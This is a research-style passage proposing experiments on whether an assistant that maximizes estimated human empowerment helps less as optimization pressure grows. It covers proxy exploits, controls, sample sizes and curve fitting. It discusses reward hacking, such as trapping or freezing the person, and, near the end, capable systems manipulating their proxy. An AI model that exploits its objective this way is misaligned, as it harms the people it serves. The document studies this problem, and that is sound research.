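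An estimator's accuracy on held-out data may be a poor guide to how reliable it stays under optimization. Bakshi and Bose trained reward models that agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out comparisons, yet harder search against them cut the true return by as much as 76%. With 2,000 comparisons instead of 500, harder search no longer lowered the true return on the drawer task, raising it from 899 to 948, but it still cut the return from 977 to 319 on a task in which the arm slides a plate. In their theory, which covers rewards that are linear in known features, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to how much more widely the planner's candidate plans vary than the labeled examples did. If the same holds for empowerment, an estimator trained while the assistant mostly stood still would need far more experience before it could safely rank plans that move many blocks.

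The kind of error in the simulator matters too. With a perfect simulator, choosing among 75 candidates raised the rate at which Khattar and colleagues' robot completed tasks safely by 6 percentage points. The gain was still 4.9 points when the simulated arm responded too weakly and 4.0 when it responded too strongly, but only 0.7 when the predicted positions of objects had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters. On average, then, random error removed most of the benefit of selection but did no harm, which fits the earlier argument about Gaussian noise. Some tasks did get worse. With the random errors, the robot completed a soda-can handover in 50% of episodes with 5 candidates and 10% with 75, though each figure comes from only ten episodes.

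Khattar and colleagues also caution that the drop in safe completion on the tasks near human hands, described earlier, is not overoptimization in the strict sense, because the predicted score of the chosen actions fell too.

A more precise estimator could also lower success. Suppose the 1% plan is no longer an exploit but really does raise the person's empowerment, by blocking an alcove they want to enter. A precise estimator ranks this plan first, so the curve is the same as before. A crude estimator that cannot tell blocking the alcove from clearing a path picks between them at random, in proportion to how often the base policy draws each one. Success then rises toward 87% and never falls.

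An experimenter can test this by varying the number of rollouts or the amount of experience while keeping the base policy and horizon fixed, and by including a run with exact empowerment as the limit. If the peak keeps moving outward up to that limit, the main hypothesis holds. If it stops early or moves back, the improved estimator is revealing objective mismatch.

Penalizing uncertainty is another way to test what causes the fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance under plain best-of-n selection rose and then fell, while a version that subtracted an uncertainty estimate from the scores of unusual answers kept improving as n grew. An experimenter could train several ESR networks and subtract their disagreement from the score. This should remove a fall caused by errors in unfamiliar states, but not one caused by objective mismatch, because the networks would agree that a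 person outside a blocked alcove has more options. Errors that all the networks share would also remain.

### The empowerment horizon and the length of trips

With a horizon of one step, empowerment depends only on a person's immediate surroundings. With a very long horizon, it may not depend on position. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes a maze in which a person can reach every square from every other within 100 steps. If the maze has 100 squares, empowerment at that horizon is log2 100, or 6.6 bits, at every position. Exact empowerment then gives the assistant no reason to prefer one position to another, and if it uses an estimate, any preference comes from estimation errors. A sealed door that cuts off part of the maze would still lower empowerment, but an obstacle that triples the length of a trip would not, as long as every square can still be reached within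 100 steps.

The main hypothesis is that the peak is highest when the horizon is about as long as the person's trips. If Cannell's argument is right, longer horizons should keep reducing the harm. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that their assistant did worse with a 12-step horizon than with a 3-step one. This favors the main hypothesis, but they compared only a few settings on two tasks.

The choice of horizon can also have arbitrary effects. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) notes that some empowerment values change depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Suppose a person must move every turn and starts in a hub with four side rooms, each of which leads only back to the hub. Their empowerment is 2 bits at horizons of 1, 3 and 5, and 0 bits at 2, 4 and 6. Allowing them to stay put removes this alternation. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training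 with Empowerment* (2025) combines several horizons with a discount factor, so the score doesn't depend on any single one.

Empowerment has no default parameter settings to copy. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* reports that the horizon, the time step size and the amount of noise interact and need to be chosen for each domain. The paper describes an informal search for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behavior. Doing the same in an overoptimization experiment would mean tuning the proxy against the outcome.

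Yang and colleagues always used a horizon of 3 steps, on 5×5 grids where the farthest trip takes at least 8. Their estimator also measures less than their definition covers. It computes how much information the person's first action gives about where they end up, with random moves filling the remaining steps. For someone who steps left or right along an endless line, the score falls from 1 bit at a horizon of one step to 0.31 bits at three, because the random moves obscure the effect of the first choice. Channel capacity instead rises from 1 bit to 2. Lengthening the horizon in this code would therefore probably lower the score, and the result would not test Cannell's claim.

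The test that takes the least work keeps the horizon fixed and varies how far away the goals are. The proxy and the assistant stay the same, so only the gold measure has to be rerun, for example with goals at half, one, two and four times the horizon. A second set of runs, using exact empowerment at several horizons, would then check whether the peak depends on the ratio of goal distance to horizon rather than on distance alone.

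### How concentrated the goals are

Ellis and colleagues argue that empowerment leads an assistant to take "broadly useful actions that are helpful for the most people". This gives good reason to expect the assistant to help on average, but little reason to expect it to help someone with an unusual goal.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a related result for chatbots. As training strengthens a chatbot's preference for one fixed weighting of criteria, its answers concentrate on the best ones under that weighting. If some users weigh the criteria differently and would prefer another answer, strong enough training leaves them worse off than a system that learned their weights before choosing. An assistant that maximizes empowerment likewise applies one fixed objective to people with different goals. However, an assistant that cannot see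 a person's goal cannot choose the way the system in the proof does. The theorem shows a loss relative to that ideal, but it does not show that success falls below its starting level.

The alcove example gives a more precise prediction if the 1% plan blocks the alcove, raising success to 95% for everyone whose goal lies elsewhere and cutting it to 0% for people who want to enter. The other two plans work as before for both groups.

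| Share of goals inside the alcove | Peak of the average curve | Success at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5.3% | none | rises toward at least 90% |
| 10% | n = 15 | 89% |
| 50% | n = 9 | 85% |
| 100% | n = 7 | 82% |

For people who want the alcove, the peak is at n = 7 in every row, but averaging across goals hides this. The measured location of the peak therefore depends partly on the mix of goals the experimenter chose.

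The direction of the shift depends on where the goals are concentrated as well as how concentrated they are. If 80% of goals are at a junction that connects several rooms, raising empowerment tends to bring the person closer to what they want, and the curve may not turn down at all. An experiment should therefore separately vary how concentrated the goals are and how empowered a person is on reaching one.

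### The simulated human's competence

Competent people can walk around obstacles and cope with extra options, so their success should fall less steeply past the peak.

The three-plan example shows why the peak's location is harder to predict. Suppose a person succeeds 88% of the time with an idle assistant and 90% when the assistant clears their path. If an exploit still cuts their success to 10%, the peak is at n = 1, because they have almost nothing to gain from help. If they can work around most of the damage and still succeed 80% of the time, the peak is at n = 6, and the whole curve stays between 80% and 89%. A person who succeeds only 20% of the time without help has a later peak, at n = 10. A less competent person can therefore appear to tolerate more optimization pressure simply because they need more help.

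An experimenter can separate these effects by running the same frozen assistants with a planner, a greedy human and a planner that makes random mistakes, and recording how well each human does with an idle assistant. If the estimator contains a model of the person, as Heitzig and Potham's measure does, the experiment should vary the model's assumed competence separately from the simulated human's actual competence. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the modeled person also expects the assistant to take the worst action that its commitments do not rule out, which gives the assistant a reason to make commitments. This assumption is worth testing too, because a simulated human who trusts the assistant more than that would behave differently from the model.

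### What the assistant can do

Giving an assistant more actions gives it more ways both to help and to exploit the score. The published comparison covers harm to bystanders and reports only endpoints, but it suggests that a more capable assistant does not always do more harm. In Yang and colleagues' random layouts, an assistant that could push and pull adjacent boxes lowered the bystander's empowerment in 56% of cases, compared with 31% for one that could move any box from anywhere. When the latter could also freeze the bystander, the figure was 27%. For an assistant that inferred the user's goal, adding the ability to freeze the bystander raised the figure from 58% to 96%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment-maximizing assistant gains little by freezing a bystander because the empowerment estimator already assumes that the bystander moves randomly.

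Freezing the person creates another problem, which depends on how the experimenter defines exact empowerment. Under the convention that the assistant stands still after its plan, a person frozen one step at a time always counts as free to move from the next step. If the assistant freezes them at the mouth of the three-cell tunnel described earlier, they keep more empowerment than if it blocked the tunnel or let them reach the dead end. An assistant that maximizes this score should therefore keep freezing the person there, even though they cannot go anywhere. If the experimenter instead calculates the score as if the assistant will keep freezing the person, the person has 0 bits and the incentive disappears. An experiment that includes freezing should use both definitions.

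A fair test also has to control how often the base policy uses the new action. If freezing is added to five other actions and the base policy chooses uniformly, 84% of ten-step plans contain at least one freeze, so the experiment mostly changes the base policy. Giving plans with a freeze a total probability of 1%, and leaving the rest of the policy unchanged, would isolate the effect of the new action. For shared controls, as in Lunar Lander, the natural setting to vary is a cap on the share of the person's commands that the assistant may override, from 0% to 100%.

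### Bottlenecks and irreversible moves

When one door is the only way to several places, a single bad move can block many goals. Empowerment may barely fall, since closing off one cell in 25 lowers it by only 0.06 bits, even if that cell is the person's goal. An assistant can easily recover 0.06 bits elsewhere, so harm should appear first in small rooms behind a single door. But a bottleneck that starts out closed makes help more valuable, and could raise the peak.

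Irreversible moves matter more as the assistant makes more choices. In the three-plan example, suppose the assistant chooses ten times in an episode, clearing a path once is enough, and an exploit does permanent damage. Success then depends only on the total number of draws, so ten choices with n = 7 give the same success rate as one choice with n = 70. Even n = 1 is past the peak, with 82% success, and the rate falls to 75% at n = 2. If the assistant could undo an exploit at its next choice, the damage would last only a step or so each time, and the peak would come at a larger n.

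The gridworld makes it easy to change one thing at a time. Letting the assistant pull boxes as well as push them makes its moves easier to reverse, but it also gives the assistant more ways to help. Comparing a door that locks permanently with one that anybody can reopen isolates reversibility better. To test the effect of bottlenecks, the experimenter can add a second door to the same room while keeping the number of cells unchanged.

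### Quality of the base policy

A base policy that already helps leaves less for selection to find. Keeping the exploit at 1% and changing how often the base policy clears a path gives:

| Idle / clear a path | Success at n = 1 | Peak | Success at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 4% | 61% | n = 16 | 65% | 1.02 nats |
| 69% / 30% | 69% | n = 7 | 82% | 0.87 nats |
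| 10% / 89% | 86% | n = 2 | 88% | 0.07 nats |

So a good base policy should peak early and high, with only a small gain. Bakshi and Bose's drawer results, described earlier, fit this. With a reward model trained on 500 comparisons, best-of-n selection scored below a single noisy action once n reached 16. Gao and colleagues, in contrast, found that two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Both were ordinary language models, and the difference between them may have been too small to show the effect.

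The table holds the exploit's frequency constant, but in practice it may vary. A policy that imitates helpful people should rarely produce exploits, so selection would become harmful later. To test the two influences separately, an experimenter can mix an imitation policy with random moves in several proportions and measure how often each mixture draws plans whose estimated empowerment far exceeds their exact empowerment. The experimenter can then add or remove such plans until their frequency is the same in every mixture.

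### Why little information favors little pressure

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general reason to expect a peak. In their model, a designer has a true reward for every possible outcome but can give the agent only a proxy, fixed in advance. The agent knows the environment and picks whatever policy maximizes the proxy. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be acceptable, and prove that

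bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the largest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome on purpose. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. In the first, the chance of yes is the safety threshold. In the second, it is roughly the true reward that an agent would get by maximizing an unrelated objective (the mean plus half a standard deviation). If the threshold is 0.5, the unrelated objective yields 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

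The division by p arises because any single safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable. If it is, the agent takes the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, so the proxy must score a safe outcome highest whichever outcomes are attainable.

The conclusion changes when optimization pressure is limited. Marklund and colleagues let the agent maximize λ times the proxy minus its KL divergence from a harmless starting policy. They prove that, for any positive number of bits of information, some proxy and some λ above zero beat the starting level, provided that some of the equally good-looking starting policies turn out better than others. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". Since weak pressure can help and strong pressure on a poorly informed proxy is dangerous, the result fits a curve with a peak. However, they prove only that a suitable proxy exists, not that empowerment is one or where its peak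 would be.

The bound's assumptions only partly fit empowerment. It assumes that the proxy is fixed in advance and scores outcomes, which is true of a frozen empowerment estimator. It also assumes that the proxy contains little information about the true reward. Empowerment is an extreme case, because it contains no information about which goal a particular person has. Under the model, an assistant that maximizes empowerment should therefore do no better than one with an unrelated objective, but Du and colleagues' assistant freed the trapped person in every trial.

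The likely explanation is that a person in the environment supplies the missing information by acting. Marklund and colleagues assume that the outcomes an agent can bring about are independent of the true reward. That fails when the assistant opens four doors and the person walks through the one they want. Their model also assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is known, but an assistant computes empowerment from how the environment works. The bound further assumes that rewards are unrelated across outcomes, or across groups of similar outcomes, but real preferences are more orderly.

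This suggests that the peak should come earlier as the assistant's control grows. The more an assistant can block, freeze or override the person, the less the person's own choices determine the outcome, and the closer the situation comes to the model. The experiments on action sets could test this by measuring how much of the outcome still depends on the person's goal.

A small gridworld is a weak test of the theorem itself. If a person wants one of 25 cells and the assistant can bring about any of them, p is close to 1 and the bound is only about half a bit for a threshold of 50%. Marklund and colleagues' argument is strongest in environments with so many possible outcomes that any particular one is usually out of reach, and a gridworld curve that never turned down would be little evidence about those environments.

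## A complete protocol and how to read its results

The study proposed here tests whether an assistant's help peaks and then declines as it maximizes estimated empowerment harder, and what causes any decline. The main version runs in a gridworld small enough for a program to score every plan the assistant could make. The numbers are suggestions, since nobody has run this study.

### The gridworld study

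1. Generate 1,000 layouts, each a 5×5 grid with four wall cells and two blocks that only the assistant can move. That leaves 21 open cells and 3,990 arrangements of the person and the blocks. Yang and colleagues publish pseudocode for a layout generator that always starts the user boxed in. Use such starts for half of the layouts and random starts for the rest, because people who always start trapped gain unusually much from help. Discard layouts in which walls cut off an open cell.
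2. Fix the definition of exact empowerment. Here it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the person can reach in three moves while the assistant stands still. Repeat the study later with six moves.
3. In each layout, randomly split the 20 open cells other than the person's starting cell into ten training goals and ten held-out goals. Weight the held-out goals in three ways: evenly, with 80% of the weight on one cell and its two nearest held-out neighbors, and with all the weight on the two cells that leave the person the least empowerment.
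4. Use two simulated humans. One always takes the shortest route and, if there is none, walks as close to the goal as it can and waits. The other does the same but makes a random move 10% of the time. The deadline is three times the number of steps the first human needs with an assistant that knows the goal.
5. Give the assistant nine actions: moving either block in one of four directions, or standing still. It commits to a plan of four moves and then stands still, so it has 6,561 possible plans. The base policy picks a random training goal 90% of the time and uses the plan that a goal-knowing assistant would choose for it. The other 10% of the time it picks any plan at random.
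6. Build three proxies: the number of distinct end cells in 10 random rollouts, the variance of the end position in 10 rollouts, and the contrastive method ESR, trained on the base policy's episodes with training goals. Make ten independent versions of each and freeze them. For the rollout proxies, draw the rollouts once per arrangement and store the result. If the program redraws them on every visit, the errors average out and the assistant has much less to exploit.
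7. Score each plan by the average estimate over the first 12 steps, averaged over the ten training goals.
8. Raise the pressure in two ways. For best-of-n, use powers of two from 1 to 65,536. With every plan scored, the program can calculate how often each one wins instead of drawing samples. For planning, let the assistant search one, two, three or four moves ahead and replan after every move, so it compares 9, 81, 729 or 6,561 sequences each time.
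9. At every level, record the proxy score, exact empowerment, success under each weighting of the held-out goals, and KL divergence from the base policy.

The definition in step 2 depends on what counts as a state. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), a study of agents trained to maximize empowerment, reports that its results are sensitive to how the agent represents the world. Du and colleagues counted the positions of the person and the blocks, while Yang and colleagues' estimator records only the person's position. The two definitions agree here because the person can't move anything. They would differ if the experimenter added loose objects for the person to push, so the experimenter has to choose one before producing any curves.

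The program should first reproduce two known results. In the row of five cells with a turntable, the variance proxy should produce a peak in both exact empowerment and success. In the room with the alcove, exact empowerment should rise while success falls. If the program fails to reproduce either pattern, we can't trust it to detect that pattern in a random layout.

For each simulated human, the best-of-n curves require a table of success for every combination of 6,561 plans, 10 held-out goals and 1,000 layouts, which takes 65.6 million short episodes to fill. The same table works for every proxy and goal weighting, since only the scores and weights change. Adding reinforcement learning would take more compute. Yang and colleagues report about three minutes of training per assistant and layout on one high-end graphics card, so 100 layouts, three proxies and five training runs each would take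 about 75 hours.

### Four controls

The least obvious control is an assistant that maximizes a random number assigned to each arrangement. In the earlier three-plan example, success averaged over random rankings still falls from 68.5% at n = 1 to 53% at large n, because selection makes the rare, harmful plan more common whenever it happens to rank high. A real proxy also pushes the assistant toward unusual plans, so part of any decline may have nothing to do with empowerment. The random control shows how large that part could be.

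The second control maximizes exact empowerment. Any fall in its success rate comes from objective mismatch or from the search.

Another assistant is given the person's goal and chooses among the same plans, so its success rate is the highest possible with those plans. Its best-of-n curve can't fall, because a larger n only gives it more plans to choose from. If its planning curve falls, the planner is causing the drop.

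The last control infers the person's goal by keeping a probability for each of the 20 possible cells and updating these probabilities after each of the person's moves, as in Du and colleagues' gridworld. It uses information that the empowerment assistant doesn't, so it helps show whether maximizing empowerment is worthwhile at all, even at the best level of pressure. Du and colleagues also suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck, as happened when the assistant blocked the true goal.

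Yang and colleagues' main text describes this control as an assistant that infers the user's goal, but their appendix says that an assistant maximizing the user's chance of reaching the goal can observe that goal. If so, this control would be the same as the goal-knowing control, so anyone borrowing it should check the code.

### How many episodes

Suppose the assistant's success rate is 80% at one level of pressure and 82% at another. With N independent episodes at each level, the standard error of the difference is

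√[(0.82 × 0.18 + 0.80 × 0.20) / N] = √(0.3076 / N)

About 3,100 episodes per level give a standard error of 0.01, which makes a difference of two percentage points equal to two standard errors. With that many episodes, half of all studies would still measure a true two-point difference as less than two standard errors. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 6,000 episodes per level.

Pairing greatly reduces this. If both levels are tested on the same layouts and goals, only the cases with different outcomes matter. If 4% of cases succeed only at the higher pressure and 2% only at the lower, the variance of the paired difference is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0596 instead of 0.3076. About 600 cases are then enough for the difference to reach two standard errors, and about 1,200 are enough to detect it four times out of five. Pairing works well here because neighboring values of n often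 select the same plan, and the same plan gives the shortest-route human exactly the same result. A small pilot can measure how often the outcomes differ.

Episodes in the same layout are not independent, since one badly placed block can make several goals unreachable. If outcomes within a layout have a correlation of 0.2, ten goals provide as much information as 3.6 independent ones. The 3,100 episodes needed without pairing therefore increase to about 8,600, or 860 layouts. Using 1,000 layouts covers this and leaves some margin for the paired comparisons. The two-cell weighting needs that margin because it uses only two goals per layout.

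Yang and colleagues used 100 layouts per condition to estimate how often the assistant harmed a bystander, with standard errors of up to 5 points. Two such estimates must be about 14 points apart to differ by two standard errors. This precision is enough to detect their largest contrast but far too coarse to locate a peak.

### Predicting the high-pressure results

The experimenter should fit curves to the success rates from n = 1 to n = 64, write down predictions for larger n, and only then let the program calculate the rest. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula in this way. With d again the square root of the KL divergence, four formulas for the gain over the base policy are worth trying:

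- d(a − b·d), their best-of-n formula.
- d(a − b·log d), their reinforcement learning formula.
- d(a − b·log(1 + d)), which they rejected for reinforcement learning because it extrapolated much worse. Unlike the formula they kept, it has a finite slope at zero.
- a(1 − exp(−b·d)), which levels off and never falls.

The last formula is included in case a curve without a peak fits the data best. All four have two coefficients, so none gains an advantage from extra flexibility.

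Errors at high optimization pressure should decide between the formulas, because a good fit at low pressure is weak evidence for a formula. In Aouad and colleagues' comparison of formulas for the effect of training data, the two best formulas fit the smallest proxy almost equally well, and a paired test on the evaluation prompts detected no difference between them.

The three-plan example shows how badly extrapolation can fail. Fitting d(a − b·d) to its success rates at n = 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the usual KL formula, gives a = 0.152 and b = 0.022. The fitted curve is still rising at n = 64, where it predicts 89% success, but the true rate is 52%. The base policy draws the exploit 1% of the time, so the exploit has little effect up to n = 8 but is selected almost half of the time at n = 64. An experimenter who stopped at n = 8 would have seen a smooth curve that fit closely and drawn the wrong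 conclusion from it. If all four formulas fail in this way, low-pressure tests can't certify this proxy at higher pressure.

### An interval for the peak

The bootstrap gives an interval for the peak's location. Each of 2,000 repetitions draws, with replacement, 1,000 layouts from the original 1,000 and ten proxy versions from the original ten, then recalculates the curve and records the n with the highest success. The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded values. If the highest success often falls at n = 65,536, the data don't establish an upper limit, and the report should say that the peak is "at least" the interval's lower end.

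The interval will often be wide because curves are flat near their peaks. In the three-plan example, every n from 5 to 10 gives a success rate within one percentage point of the peak at n = 7. Reporting only "n = 7" would overstate the experiment's precision.

The measured height of the peak is usually too high, because it is the highest of many noisy readings. Suppose the true success rate is 80% at all 17 values of n, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest reading will average 81.8%. Aouad and colleagues took the largest average gain on their grid as each proxy's peak gain. The bias in their results is probably small, because neighboring values of n shared the same pool of answers and so their errors were correlated. It would be larger with fewer prompts or fresh samples at each n.

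A simple remedy is to choose the best n on half of the layouts and measure success at that n on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. The average slightly understates the true peak, because the chosen n will sometimes be a little above or below the best one.

Measuring the size of the fall has the same problem. Karwowski and colleagues scale the true reward so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then subtract the highest score at any pressure from the score at full pressure, and count any nonzero result as overoptimization. This works because a program solved each of their small environments almost exactly. With noisy measurements of 17 equally good pressure levels, a level other than the last would score highest 94% of the time, so nearly every flat curve would seem to have a peak. A stricter rule, fixed in advance, would be to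 report a peak only if success at the highest pressure is at least two percentage points and two standard errors below the cross-checked peak.

### What each outcome would mean

| Result | Most natural reading | Rival explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peak in the tested range | The proxy is safe up to this pressure, for these goals | Search too weak to find bad plans, or goals too close to the proxy | Compare with the goal-knowing assistant; look at the goals that cost options |
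| Peak in both exact empowerment and success | Estimator error | Any score would favor unusual, harmful plans | Compare with the random score; maximize exact empowerment |
| Peak in success alone | Objective mismatch | Flawed simulated human, or a horizon shorter than the person's trips | Switch to the shortest-route human; use the longer horizon |
| Success falls from the start | The proxy conflicts with what the person wants | The base policy is already near the ceiling, or the peak lies between n = 1 and n = 2 | Start from a random base policy; apply weaker pressure by tilting |
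| Peak only for concentrated goals | Average success hides losses for some people | The chosen cells happen to be hard to reach | Move the concentration around; group goals by the empowerment they leave |

An experiment with no peak is the easiest to misread. If the goal-knowing assistant also gains little between n = 64 and n = 65,536, there are few better or worse plans left to find, and the flat curve is weak evidence about the proxy. The peak can also be missing because the goals are too close to the proxy. Evenly weighted goals and a human who takes the shortest route can hardly reveal objective mismatch, so the main test is the goals that leave the person with few options.

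When success falls while exact empowerment rises, goal revelation helps to show why. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* defines it as the mutual information between the person's goal and the path that follows, and proves that it can't exceed closed-loop empowerment. If ten equally likely goals all lead to different paths, revelation is log2 10, or 3.32 bits. Suppose the assistant blocks the three-cell tunnel, and people who want any of its cells now stop at the mouth, like those who want the mouth itself. Revelation then falls to 2.52 bits because four goals share a path.

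If success falls and revelation doesn't, the person's goal still determines what happens, but the result is wrong or late. A detour that makes everybody miss the deadline would have this effect, as would swapped controls, which the shortest-route human would never learn to work around. A looser deadline or a human that adapts might fix these failures but wouldn't reopen the tunnel.

In simulations of random one-step environments, *Goal Revelation* found that empowerment and goal attainment agreed on the best state only about half the time. A gap between the peaks of exact empowerment and success is therefore normal, and how much success is lost matters more than whether there is a gap.

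If success falls only for the simulated human who makes random moves, the experimenter can compute Heitzig and Potham's power measure with that human's true error rate and plot it as another curve. If this curve falls along with success, the person had more options than they could use reliably, and it would be misleading to say that they wanted fewer.

### A smaller version in Overcooked

The Overcooked version uses one kitchen, Cramped Room, where the variance-based assistant had done far worse than a random one. It has ten recipes, seven for training and three held out. A planner that knows the recipe plays the human's part. The two proxies are the variance of random rollouts and a frozen ESR estimate. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to increase the proxy, starting from a base policy that imitates ordinary help. The experimenter saves the assistant at five KL divergences from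 that policy and measures how often the pair serves the requested soup before a deadline. This version keeps the random and goal-knowing controls.

Computing exact empowerment over a useful horizon is impractical in this game. The game has six actions, so a program can check all 216 sequences of three moves. But a soup takes 20 steps to cook, and there are about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of 20 moves. Merging sequences that lead to the same kitchen state would shorten the calculation, though the number of possible states also grows quickly.

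Without the middle curve, "peak in both" can't be distinguished from "peak in success alone". The experiment can still show whether the proxy has a peak, roughly where it lies, and which proxy can be optimized further before results decline. It can't show whether a better estimator would fix the decline, and it has no assistant that maximizes exact empowerment for comparison.

The experimenter can recover some of this by pausing several times to retrain ESR on the optimized assistant's own episodes. Retraining should shrink errors in unfamiliar states but leave objective mismatch in place, so if the peak moves outward, that is evidence of estimator error. Under Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, if the coefficients stay the same and distances add up across rounds, k rounds with a fresh proxy each time give a gold score b·d·log k higher than one round at the same total distance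 d. Four rounds would put the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short, and nobody has tested it for empowerment.

Success rates also give a lower bound on empowerment. *Goal Revelation* proves that goal revelation is at least the KL divergence between the rate at which people achieve their own goal and the rate expected by chance. Empowerment is at least as large as goal revelation, so the same bound applies to it. With three equally likely recipes, the chance rate is about 33%. If the person gets the requested soup 80% of the time, their empowerment is at least 0.66 bits. If success drops to 40%, the bound drops to 0.01 bits, but empowerment may still be high, so a low bound doesn't show that the person has lost influence.

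Training the proxies will take more computing than running episodes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports ESR's average score in Cramped Room with a margin of ±4.08 points, based on 15 training runs. If that margin is a standard error, halving it would take about 60 runs, or 300 to 600 hours of computing. Running thousands of episodes with a single trained proxy would measure that proxy precisely but give a poor estimate of how the method performs across training runs.

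### Real people and more capable assistants

The simulated human never changes its goal, never gets annoyed and never comes to rely on the assistant. In the study, it counts as helped if it reaches its assigned cell, even if the assistant did something on the way that a real person would have objected to. The assistant also sees every move the simulated human makes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* names this as a limitation of ESR, because a person's actions may be hard to observe in practice.

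No one could draw the middle curve for a real user either. *Active Inference* (2026) separates the control that an environment allows, the control that an agent believes it has, and the control that it can actually exercise. Researchers can calculate the first in small simulations but typically not in large, complex environments, and the paper offers no workable definition of the last, which matters most for a person. A trial with real users could confirm that success falls at a pressure chosen in simulation, but researchers would need another way to explain the fall.

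More capable assistants could fail in ways that can't occur with a frozen table of scores. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their results to capture adversarial cases, in which the optimized system manipulates its proxy, because their models were too weak to do it. They warn that such behavior might appear suddenly and break the trends they measured. The gridworld assistant chooses among 6,561 block movements and can't alter the estimator, hide information from it or change what the person wants. A flat curve up to n = 65,536 would therefore be no evidence that a system with those abilities is safe at any optimization pressure. A falling curve would be more informative, since it would show that the objective can fail even without them.
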